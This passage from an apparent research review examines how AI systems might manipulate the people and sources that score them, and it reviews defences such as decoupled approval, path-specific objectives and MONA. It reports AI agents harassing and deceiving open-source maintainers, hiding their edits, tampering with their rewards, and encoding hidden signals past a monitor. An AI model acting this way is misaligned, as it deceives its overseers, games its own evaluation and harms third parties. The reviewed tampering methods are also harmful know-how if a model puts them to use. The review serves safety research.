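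The manipulator did worse in the market itself but gained significantly on its contract. Traders' combined gains rose when the manipulator's profit on the contract was included, but the gains from trading alone fell, and whoever held the other side of the contract would normally lose. An administrator who checked the data behind this benchmark would find only genuine trades at genuine prices.

Other manipulation strategies work by misleading traders. In spoofing, a trader places orders she intends to cancel so that others misjudge supply or demand. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, describes an earlier experiment in which a learning agent discovered spoofing, though no one intended it to, because the other simulated traders watched the list of open orders. Cartea (2023), in *Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic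 Markets?*, derived conditions under which an algorithm will learn to spoof and found that Nasdaq market data met them. Byrd investigates a newer risk, in which a trading agent also controls a language model and can try to move prices by posting on social media.

### When noise hides the opportunity

A system may be unable to find a profitable manipulation even when one exists. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) tested this in a simulated market where an order twenty times the size of another moves the price only 35% further. A trader can therefore profit by buying a little at each of 20 steps, pushing the price up each time, and then selling everything at once near the top.

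Each order also has a cost that grows with the square of its size, so the strategy works only with small amounts. By the model's formula, buying 0.07 units at each step and then selling them all earns about 0.0005 on average in the model's currency. Buying a whole unit at each step loses about 0.1.

The learning agent received only the time, the price and its own holdings as inputs, and it trained on 500 simulated rounds. Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it with a method that was given the correct equations for the market but had to estimate their constants from past orders. The table shows average profits in new rounds at three levels of random price movement. The p-value is the probability of an average profit at least as far from zero as the agent's if its true average profit were zero.

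| Random price movement | Learning agent | p-value for the agent | Correct equations, 5,000 past orders | Correct equations, 500 past orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.0013 | −0.107 |
| 0.003 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | −0.256 |
| 0.0168 | 0.0011 | 0.40 | −0.408 | −0.594 |

With little or moderate noise, the agent found a profitable manipulation without being told how the market worked. With the same amount of data, the method that was given the market's equations lost money on average, because its estimates of the constants were often far from the true values. At the highest noise level, the agent's profit was indistinguishable from luck.

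The highest noise level is also the most realistic. Tsaknaki and colleagues based it on the price movements of Microsoft shares in 2018, and the agent succeeded only when prices moved less than a fifth as much. Even a strategy calculated with full knowledge of the market made no significant profit in 1,000 rounds at the highest level. The strategy's expected profit doesn't depend on the noise, but it would take roughly 50,000 rounds at that level to be reasonably confident that the expected profit was above zero.

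The agent also had less to discover than the paper's title suggests. Its reward at each step favoured buying, and when the researchers reversed the sign of that part of the reward, the agent sold first instead. The rules required it to finish with no holdings. Steady buying followed by a forced sale is already the basic form of a manipulation in this market, so the agent mainly had to learn to keep its orders small.

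Ratings and verdicts are slow and noisy, so a system that learned only from its own results might never detect its own small influence on them. The delay and noise offer less protection with a language model, because its training text already describes how lenders, auditors and analysts react to bad news.

### Editing the reward and skewing the choices

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) gave the first known demonstration of reward tampering in a language model that emerged from training on milder misbehaviour. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from agreeing with a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. They then tested it on a final task that they had never trained it on, in which it had access to a version of its own code, including the part that calculated its reward.

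The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of these it also altered a file to hide the edit. A model trained only to be helpful made no attempt to edit its reward in 100,000 trials.

The experiment is good evidence that one kind of cheating can lead to another, but its setting was artificial. The researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training, and gave it a private place to plan. The edited files weren't used in the model's actual training, so the tampering couldn't reinforce itself. The model was also much weaker than those of 2026, so the rate of one in 730 is a poor guide to what current systems would do.

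A model can also affect its training without changing any files. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of a model's responses and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the first model's reward. People can choose only between responses the model has written, and their choices don't record their reasons.

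Hahm and colleagues built a model to exploit this. When a prompt contained the words "can you", the model was about equally likely to give a helpful response that mentioned "AI", whether or not it was relevant, or a poor response that left the word out. GPT-4.1, standing in for the human judges, then ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts by how helpful and harmless they were. The researchers kept the best and worst response to each prompt as a training pair.

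In 41% of the pairs, only the preferred response mentioned "AI", while in 0.12% only the rejected one did. But when the responses were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word in 79% of pairs. When people compared the responses in a survey, the overall pattern was nearly the same, at 36% and 1.3%.

The reward model nevertheless learned to reward the word itself, and gave the version that mentioned "AI" a higher reward in 77% of otherwise similar pairs. After training on these rewards, the share of the model's responses that mentioned "AI" rose from 19% to 100%. Hahm and colleagues also tested nine more worrying biases, including sexism, promotion of Tesla and Coca-Cola, and self-preservation. All nine became more common under a simpler method, in which the model writes up to 16 responses and the reward model selects one.

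The judges in this experiment correctly chose the better responses. An auditor could be in the same position. Suppose an AI accountant offers her two drafts of each note to the accounts. One is clear but uses an aggressive accounting treatment, and the other is muddled but uses a cautious one. She picks the clear drafts because she can follow them, and the developer trains the system on her choices. The system then learns to use the aggressive treatment as well as to write clearly, although she never approved of that treatment.

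Hahm and colleagues found that the trigger words in their setup were unnecessary. Without them, selecting the best of 16 responses still raised the share that mentioned "AI" from 45% to 97%. Selection increased the share of biased responses only when they were better than the others, but a slight advantage was enough to raise it from 11% to 33%.

Replacing the reward model didn't help either. Four independent reward models that preferred responses without the word "AI" still selected more of the biased responses, because those were better written. Training on the skewed preference data also raised the share of responses that mentioned "AI" in two models that nobody had built to tamper, from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other.

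The paper leaves open whether ordinary training ever produces a model like the one it describes. An exact copy seems unlikely to arise by accident, but a weak link between good writing and some unwanted habit is much easier to imagine. Such a habit could spread even if the model did not detect that it was in training.

### A fake prediction that became more accurate

People can also change their behaviour because they think an AI system has predicted it. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this with a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A always contained $1. Box B contained $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The prediction was already final, so taking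 both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only box B. Someone who believed the AI could predict their choice might still take only box B, hoping to find the $3.

In the first study, 41 of 100 people took only box B when they believed an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had filled the box. In a second study of 601 people, 42–45% took only box B with the AI and 15% did with a random generator. Telling participants that an AI had made the prediction was enough to change their choices, even though no AI made any predictions in these studies. Participants guessed that the AI would be right about 62% of the time, although nobody had told them how accurate it was.

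The effect also occurs when a human makes the prediction. In a third study, 303 people read about similar choices in everyday life, such as whether to attend a second job interview after one employer had predicted whether they would. They gave up the extra option in 11% of cases when there was no prediction, 27% when an AI had made one, and 37% when a human expert had.

The fourth study tested whether such a prediction could come true. Its 201 participants faced the same choice five times and saw the AI's prediction after each round. The AI always predicted that they would take only box B if they were in one group of 100, or both boxes if they were among the other 101. The predictions never changed, but their accuracy across both groups rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last.

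The improvement came entirely from the group where the AI always predicted both boxes. In that group, the share of people who took only box B fell to 31%, while behaviour in the other group hardly changed. The people were learning about the boxes, but an evaluator who saw only the record of improvement might conclude that the AI was learning about people.

Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, and the rise in accuracy fits that description, but it is less clear that faith in the AI caused the rise. In the group that changed, box B was always empty, so anyone who took only box B got nothing and had an obvious reason to switch, whether or not they believed in the AI. Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy also stayed at about 58% throughout, so growing trust can't explain the change.

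The group that didn't change is better evidence of the AI's influence. These people found $3 in box B in every round and could have earned $4 by taking both, yet about half kept leaving the extra dollar behind. Each time they did, the prediction appeared to be right. The fourth study didn't include a third group with a random generator in all five rounds, which would have made it possible to separate these explanations.

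### Persuading people openly

An AI system that talks to the people who produce a label can influence that label more directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, a participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The table shows how far each type of human persuader moved people's ratings compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the AI moved them.

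| Human persuaders | Shift in rating, in points | Extra shift with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of them practise against the AI and study what it would have said in their earlier conversations. These debaters still remained 4.1 points behind the AI.

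When the researchers made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as a debater, it no longer did better than the coached debaters. Before the limits, its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. The limits reduced the number of checkable factual claims it made in each conversation from about 37 to about 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was giving them more false ones.

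In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is more reassuring for elections, where months may pass between a conversation and a vote, than for audits or trials. An auditor who signs an opinion on the day of the conversation has already produced the label, and changing her mind later will not withdraw it.

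### Persuading people covertly

A company would find it harder to influence people without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some of the chatbots argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds on the subject.

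Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes/no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point effect is too small to distinguish from zero.

Part of the explanation is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. Velez and colleagues had even added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But they estimate that the effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even for people who did receive an argument, and people with more of these conversations did not move further. A passing remark is probably much weaker than a long argument. The sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words in the median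 covert conversation, compared with 212 in the median open one.

Users with the covert version were slightly more likely to say the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

The small covert effect does not apply directly to a rating agency, because an analyst who asks an AI system about a borrower has already raised the subject and may discuss it for an hour. In a smaller test that is closer to this case, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either gave a balanced account or quietly favoured social media. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert campaign on basic income, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. For an analyst who must reach a decision on the subject, a slanted answer to her own question may be a bigger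 risk than a covert campaign.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments includes a judge, auditor or rating analyst whose decision is the system's reward. The trading agents learned from prices they could move, but the other traders were computer programs. Hahm and colleagues trained a model on choices between its own responses, but another model made those choices, and the people in the survey were not judging accounts or evidence. The persuasion experiments involved thousands of people, but the chatbots followed instructions and did not learn from whether they succeeded.

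Professionals may be harder to influence than survey participants. An auditor can ask for the bank statement, a colleague reviews her work, and a regulator may punish her if she gets it wrong. But the AI's main advantage in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments was the number of claims it could make, and an auditor needs time to check each one. The researchers mention the risk that AI systems could sway the people who audit them, but didn't test it.

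A direct test would need cases in which the researchers know the underlying fact. They could plant errors in some sets of accounts and have two AI systems explain the accounts to auditors. Training would reward one system whenever auditors gave a clean opinion and the other for pointing out the planted errors. If auditors passed more of the faulty accounts after talking to the first system, the difference would measure how much the reward had taught it to influence the label. Detecting a ten-point difference would take about 390 decisions in each group if auditors passed roughly half of the faulty accounts. Paying qualified auditors for that many decisions would be expensive, but the experiment would be much smaller than the persuasion experiments that researchers have already run.

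## Reported cases of interference with the source that settles a question

Outside the laboratory, people have interfered with resolution sources to make money, and AI agents have put pressure on people whose approval they wanted.

### Banks' estimates of their own costs

LIBOR, which regulators have since phased out, was meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Each working day, a panel of banks estimated their own borrowing costs. The administrator dropped the highest and lowest quarter of the estimates and averaged the rest. Traders at some of these banks held contracts whose payments depended on the average. On a contract covering $10 billion, a change of a hundredth of a percentage point was worth $250,000 over three months, so traders asked the colleagues who submitted the estimates to raise or lower them.

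Journalists questioned the LIBOR figures in 2008, and regulators later found the traders' requests in emails and chat messages. Barclays admitted misconduct in 2012 and paid about $450 million, and other banks also paid large penalties. The messages prove what the traders wanted, but it is harder to prove how far their requests moved the published rate, because nobody knows what the banks would otherwise have submitted. Individual guilt is also less settled than it once seemed. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction of Tom Hayes, the best-known trader jailed over LIBOR, because the trial judge had misdirected the jury.

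### A road junction in Myrnohrad

On 15 November 2025, Russian troops were on the outskirts of Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, and Polymarket users were betting on whether they would capture a road junction there by the end of the day. An online map of the war from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington, would settle the bets. Struct, a website that displays Polymarket data, reproduces the rules. "Yes" would win if any part of the junction was red on the map by 11:59 p.m. US Eastern time, even if Russia later lost it. Temporary errors in the map would not count.

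Someone edited ISW's map to make the junction red, although Russia had not taken the town. Polymarket paid the people who had bet on "Yes", and the red was gone by the next morning. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, some winners stood to make as much as 33,000%, or $33,000 on a $100 bet. The article gives the total staked as $1.3 million, but Struct shows only $289,000 for this bet.

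404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* first reported the map edit. In a statement on 17 November, ISW (2025) called the edit unauthorised and apologised to readers, but did not mention betting. The next day, ISW removed a researcher's name from its website. A source told Responsible Statecraft that ISW had fired him, but ISW did not confirm this.

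None of these accounts shows that the researcher placed a bet or took money from someone who did. The time of the edit is also uncertain. 404 Media puts the supposed capture just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, about 18 hours before the deadline, while ISW dates the edit to the following night. An edit shortly before the deadline would be stronger evidence that whoever made it knew about the bet. Some Polymarket users also suspect an earlier edit, made just before another bet closed, that showed Russia taking a railway in the city of Kupiansk. Rival maps did not show that advance, but mapmakers can honestly disagree about a moving front line.

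Polymarket paid out even though the rules excluded temporary errors, and an edit that lasts one night looks like one. It later began to require that such a change survive a full cycle of map updates, according to Nasha Niva's *Institute for the Study of War Employee Edited Combat Map* (2025). ISW had never agreed to settle bets and told 404 Media that it strongly objected to this use of its maps, so it had little reason to guard them against gamblers.

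### A thermometer at a Paris airport

Even a question about tomorrow's highest temperature, like the one about Dallas in *FutureWorld*, depends on a thermometer that someone may be able to tamper with.

Polymarket settled bets on the daily high temperature in Paris with readings from a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport owned by Météo-France, the national forecaster. On 15 April 2026, the temperature peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and began to fall. It then jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, and humidity fell sharply at about the same time, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). On the evening of 6 April, a jump of about 4°C had also produced the highest reading of the day.

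Mealha reports in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* that one user made almost €30,000 on 6 April by betting that the temperature would exceed 21°C when most people expected 18°C. On 15 April a trader made more than $21,000 by betting that the high would not be 18°C. People staked about $1.4 million on the two days combined, and each day's total was more than double the usual amount.

Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist, noticed the jumps because his company monitors the station for insurance policies that pay out automatically in certain weather. Members of a French weather forum also noticed the jumps. Météo-France's technicians inspected the station, and the agency then filed a tampering complaint with the airport police. The winning trader deleted their account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause, NPR (2026) reports.

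Who did it, and how, is still unknown. The hair dryer in Mealha's headline is an online rumour, and forum users have also suggested a cigarette lighter. In *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim write that a French weather association told reporters it suspected a betting scam. The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May. In July, the French gambling regulator, ANJ, ordered internet providers to block Polymarket. In *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), it still wrote only that someone "may have" hacked the sensors.

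If someone did heat the sensor, that was input tampering in the sense of Everitt and colleagues, because Polymarket applied its usual rule to a false reading. Polymarket has since moved its Paris bets to a different airport, but Mealha reports that it neither cancelled the two bets nor refunded the losers, so both remain settled on the suspect readings.

### One sentence about a missile

On 10 March 2026, an Iranian missile exploded in woodland about 500 metres from homes in Beit Shemesh, near Jerusalem. Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of The Times of Israel, wrote on the newspaper's live blog that it had hit an open area and injured nobody. Polymarket users had bet on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and the rules excluded missiles that Israel intercepted. According to CTech's *I knew I had reported accurately and would not change it*, the bet was to be settled by official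 confirmation or a consensus of news reports, so a single reporter's account could greatly affect the result.

People who had bet on "No" would win if Fabian wrote that only fragments had fallen. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, Fabian (2026) puts the total staked at more than $14 million, while CTech puts it at $23.1 million. One man told Fabian that the report would cost him and others $900,000.

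The pressure began with a polite email that asked Fabian to correct an inaccuracy. Other people soon sent similar requests, and someone circulated a forged screenshot in which he appeared to agree to the change. A bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian to rewrite the sentence. Then a man calling himself Haim sent Fabian threats with a countdown and claimed to know where he lived and how often he saw his parents.

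Fabian worked out the motive when he checked the social media accounts of people asking about the missile and found that they gambled on Polymarket. He left the sentence unchanged, went to the police and published the messages. The threats stopped, and Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved.

Fabian later told the newspaper Calcalist, which owns CTech, that the police knew who had sent the threats. Neither his account nor CTech's mentions a prosecution. He told Calcalist that he never considered changing the article, but NDTV, citing The Washington Post, reports that he briefly considered revising it. He suspects that other journalists have given in to similar pressure, but he has no example.

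### False answers in the training data

Developers already train forecasting models on settled Polymarket bets. A dataset built today could include the Myrnohrad and Paris bets, labeled with the answers Polymarket paid out on.

A few false answers would do little harm to a large dataset. Suppose a model gave Russia a 1% chance of capturing the junction. Its squared error would be 0.0001 with the true answer and 0.98 with the false one on record. On a test of 1,265 questions, the size that Turtel and colleagues used, that false answer would raise the average error by about 0.0008. Just over 30 such answers would cancel the improvement of 0.025 from training.

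The log score penalizes the error more heavily. Scored against the false answer, the model would lose 4.6 points for a forecast of 1% and 6.9 for a forecast of 0.1%. Enough cases like this would teach it to avoid very low probabilities whenever a single map or sensor decides the answer. That habit makes sense for predicting what the map will show, but not for predicting where the Russian army is.

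The risk is larger when a system can reach the source and its reward depends on the answer. An AI system would need a collaborator to heat a thermometer, but it could easily have written the first emails to Fabian, which contained only a request and an argument. It could also write to every reporter who covered the event. Its persuasion might work less well on journalists defending their own reports than on the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

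### Agents that put pressure on maintainers

Anyone can propose a change to open-source software, and the project's maintainers decide whether to accept it. A developer could use their decisions as institutional labels, for example by scoring a coding agent on how many of its changes maintainers accepted.

In February 2026, an AI agent named MJ Rathbun proposed a change to speed up matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, rejected the change because the project had reserved the task for human newcomers. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name. Mossdorf reports in *WTF* that the agent complained that its 36% speed improvement was unwelcome while Shambaugh's 25% improvement was fine.

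The agent could gain only the acceptance of its code. Its post attacking Shambaugh could not improve the code, but it could pressure him to accept it by damaging his reputation. The agent linked to the post in the public discussion of its proposal, so nobody had to uncover the attack. It published an apology after other people joined that discussion.

It is unclear how much of this the agent did without instructions. It ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run AI agents with little supervision. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the programmer Willison (2026) wrote that such an agent might well behave this way unprompted, but that its owner could just as easily have told it to. The anonymous owner later contacted Shambaugh, which confirms that someone was running the agent but does not show who decided to publish the attack.

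The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a more serious case in August 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which agents built on seven models had to solve a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and posed as them to press a maintainer for approval. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

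The maintainer's approval would have been one step on an indirect route to solving the exercise, not the agent's score. The maintainer recognised the problem and refused. AISI found no resulting harm. Its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. Until then, nobody had been monitoring the exercise for this kind of behaviour as it ran.

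AISI contributed to this behaviour by allowing internet access, switching off some safety filters and giving no instruction to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise by the intended means. But agents behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions.

In August, AISI could not tell whether the agent had understood that its targets were real. In an October follow-up that replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent. This weakens the explanation that the agent took everything for a simulation, though a model may not believe its prompt.

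An agent may also try to find out how it will be scored. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR found that OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test seemed mainly to be looking for this information.

### Why the known cases are a poor sample

These cases show that people can change or pressure a resolution source, and that AI agents can pressure a person whose approval they are seeking. They are a poor guide to how often either happens, partly because they came to light where someone could compare the source with something else or watch the interference directly. Other groups map the same front line, and other thermometers in Paris recorded no jump. Fabian had video of the explosion and copies of his own emails. Losing bettors and an insurance specialist also had good reasons to check.

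The cases people discover will tend to be the clumsy ones, because more careful interference might never attract attention. Half a degree of extra heat could have decided a bet on the temperature in Paris on a day when the true high was just below the next whole number, and few people would have questioned the reading. An AI system that talked an auditor into accepting a doubtful accounting treatment would leave a signed opinion and a plausible argument for it.

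Dividing the number of known cases by the number of settled markets would not give a reliable rate of interference. Polymarket settled 435,672 markets between January 2021 and mid-March 2026, with $54.4 billion staked, according to *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), a report from the anti-corruption research group ACDC. One false map would be a minute fraction of that total. But the count of known cases leaves out any that nobody noticed, and the total includes many bets on sports results and cryptocurrency prices, which settle quite differently from a bet on one think tank's map. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to draw a random sample of settled questions of one type and check each answer against independent evidence.

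AISI's figures are more useful because it counted its runs. Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. However, the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions AISI catalogued belonged to a single sustained effort. The models also ran with fewer restrictions than the public versions.

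The cases also don't show that training on an institutional label teaches a system to influence the institution. The bettors already wanted money, so their motive didn't come from training. AISI attributes its agent's behaviour mainly to persistence at a hard task. Training that rewards a model for finishing tasks could produce that persistence, but the evidence in AISI's report doesn't separate the effect of such training from the effect of the prompt. Researchers could test for an effect of training by running the same exercise with two versions of a model, after rewarding only one of them for winning maintainers' approval. The matplotlib case can't provide even indirect evidence about training until someone establishes what the owner told the agent to do.

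## Training and scoring methods that remove the incentive

A developer can try to make sure that agents never benefit from influencing the scorer, whether or not training taught any of these agents to pressure people. She can change what training rewards, or change the question and how she scores the answer. Researchers have tested several such methods, but only in simulations and on invented cases, so the results do not show how a real rating agency or court would respond.

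The downgrade forecaster from the earlier example is a useful test case for all of these methods. When it announces a probability p, the chance that the agency downgrades the company becomes 0.3 + 0.5p. Suppose lenders contribute 0.3p by weakening the company with a higher interest rate, and rating analysts contribute 0.2p by copying the forecast. As before, announcing 100% minimises expected squared error, and only a forecast of 60% equals the chance of a downgrade it produces. If nobody read the forecast, the chance would be 30%.

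### Planning with today's criteria

An agent gains from changing its reward function only if it will later collect rewards from the changed version. Everitt and colleagues examine an idea that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed for programs that can rewrite their own code, in which the agent plans by judging every possible future with its current reward function.

One version of the agent takes into account that a correction would change its later behaviour, so it has a reason to prevent the correction. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, where the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks, this agent avoids the user and collects rocks. The other version plans as if its current reward function will guide all its later actions, even though this may be false, so it gains nothing by causing or blocking a change to that function. In the grid, it collects diamonds, as the designer wanted.

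The argument for the safer version assumes that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. It also assumes that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on later versions of the reward function.

For the downgrade forecaster, a developer could build a model of how the agency rates companies today, freeze it, and score forecasts against the ratings the frozen model would give next year. The forecaster would then gain nothing by persuading analysts. But lenders would still react to its forecasts, and the frozen model would rightly downgrade the companies they had weakened. If the forecast is p, the chance that the frozen model downgrades the company is 0.3 + 0.3p. The best-scoring forecast is 37.5%, which produces a 41.25% chance. The forecaster now understates the risk slightly instead of exaggerating it, because with this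 weaker feedback it gains more by making a downgrade less likely.

However, borrowers respond to rating criteria, as banks did before 2008, so the criteria are not private. A frozen copy of the criteria also goes out of date when an agency changes its scale, as Moody's did in 2010.

An agent that plans with today's criteria can still feed them false information. To address this, Everitt and colleagues discuss basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. An AI accountant that falsified a ledger would still believe the company was in trouble, so the false ledger would not increase its reward. This requires the reward function to interpret those beliefs correctly, though, and an outside auditor normally sees only what the system writes.

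### Feedback on a different action

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, assume that an agent can corrupt any feedback it receives. Their method separates the action that could corrupt the feedback from the action that training reinforces. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current strategy, carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other. Training uses the answer only to adjust how often the agent chooses the action it asked about.

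Each adjustment is proportional to (d + c) × g, where d is the honest feedback, c is the corruption, and g is the change that would make the action in question more likely. If c is the same whichever action the agent asks about, c × g averages to zero because g does, so training moves the agent in the same direction, on average, as honest feedback would.

The experiment used a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The system stored feedback as the distance between two blocks, so the agent could change the feedback by pushing them.

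| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The 6% in the last row is how often an agent disturbed the blocks when it had nothing to gain. The penalty failed because the agent learned to evade the detector by moving each block a little at a time. An agent trained with a second version of decoupled approval, which used a different learning algorithm, did worse and tampered in 12% of episodes. In all the approval experiments, the "supervisor" was a program with built-in knowledge of which actions were good.

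The assumption about corruption fails for published forecasts. If the model publishes 90%, more companies get a downgrade, which improves the scores of high forecasts and worsens those of low ones. A developer could still use the idea by publishing one forecast drawn from the model and scoring another against the outcome. The scored forecast can't affect that outcome, so it scores best by matching the downgrade rate that the published forecasts produce. In the example, training settles at 60%, as ordinary retraining would. The model gains nothing by exaggerating, but its forecasts still double the number of downgrades.

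### Ignoring chosen effects

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a method in which a designer names parts of the world that the agent should not use as a means to an end. The paper calls these parts delicate if it is hard to say what state they should be in and easy to do harm by manipulating them. Examples are people's political views and the market price of an asset, which may be illegal to move deliberately. The agent maximises only the reward that its actions produce by routes that don't pass through the delicate parts. The designer calculates this reward as if those parts had developed as they would have under some harmless default action.

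In their first test, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns it a reward of 1 and a short path earns it 10, but a person is blocking the short path and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them. An agent whose reward is calculated as if the person stays put takes the long path, but it takes the short path if the person ends up in the river by accident.

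The second test used Krueger and colleagues' simulation of an article recommender. The method slowed the change in readers' interests with little effect on accuracy, but could not stop it. The simulated readers become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations alter their interests. Removing the incentive is enough only if accidental influence is mostly harmless, a condition the paper calls stability.

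If the developer of the downgrade forecaster treats the analysts' judgement as delicate, the best forecast is 37.5%, the same as with the frozen criteria. If she also treats the lenders' reactions as delicate, the best forecast is 30%.

To calculate these rewards, she needs to know what lenders and analysts would have done without the forecast. When effects span more than one step, experiments generally can't separate the paths, so she needs a reliable simulator or extra assumptions. That is feasible for a game, but much harder for a credit committee that meets in private. Stability is also doubtful, because a small accidental effect could push a company over one of Manso's credit cliffs.

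### Approving each step in advance

Some manipulation takes several steps. For example, a forecaster might spend a year building a reputation with analysts so that they copy its forecasts the year after. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to prevent such plans by limiting how far ahead the agent is trained to optimize. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, rewards each step separately. The reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing the outcome. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance.

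A proof using a causal diagram shows that this training gives the agent no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

In one experiment, a language model wrote both a program and its tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write very easy tests and then bad code that passed them. When trained with MONA, the model earned less measured reward, but its code did better on tests it had not written.

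Another test used invented loan applications, designed so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model first rewrote each application without the nationality, then decided using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. For a Welsh teacher whose income exceeded her expenses by $355 a year, it wrote that her debt-to-income ratio was very low. For an English teacher with the same finances, it warned that she had "very little disposable income". The monitor almost never detected this. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

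The hidden signals came back when approval depended on outcomes. The researchers let a frozen copy of the decision-maker finish each case and used the result as the approval for the summary. The model learned to sway the frozen copy through its tone.

This is a serious limitation for institutional labels, because an agency's rating is an outcome. If the developer rewards the forecaster according to the eventual rating, a single alarming forecast can improve its own reward, and MONA doesn't prevent manipulation that takes only one step. To avoid this, the developer would have to judge the forecaster's reasoning before the agency acts, as Chai and colleagues did when they used a second model to grade a forecaster's research. The institution's label would then no longer correct the overseer's mistakes in training. The developer would also have to avoid using later scores to choose between versions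 of the model, since Krueger and colleagues found that this kind of selection can favour exaggeration.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues expect MONA to reduce performance somewhat, because an agent can't learn an excellent plan that its overseer doesn't understand. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and fix reward hacking in those systems.

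### Scoring forecasts that nobody has read

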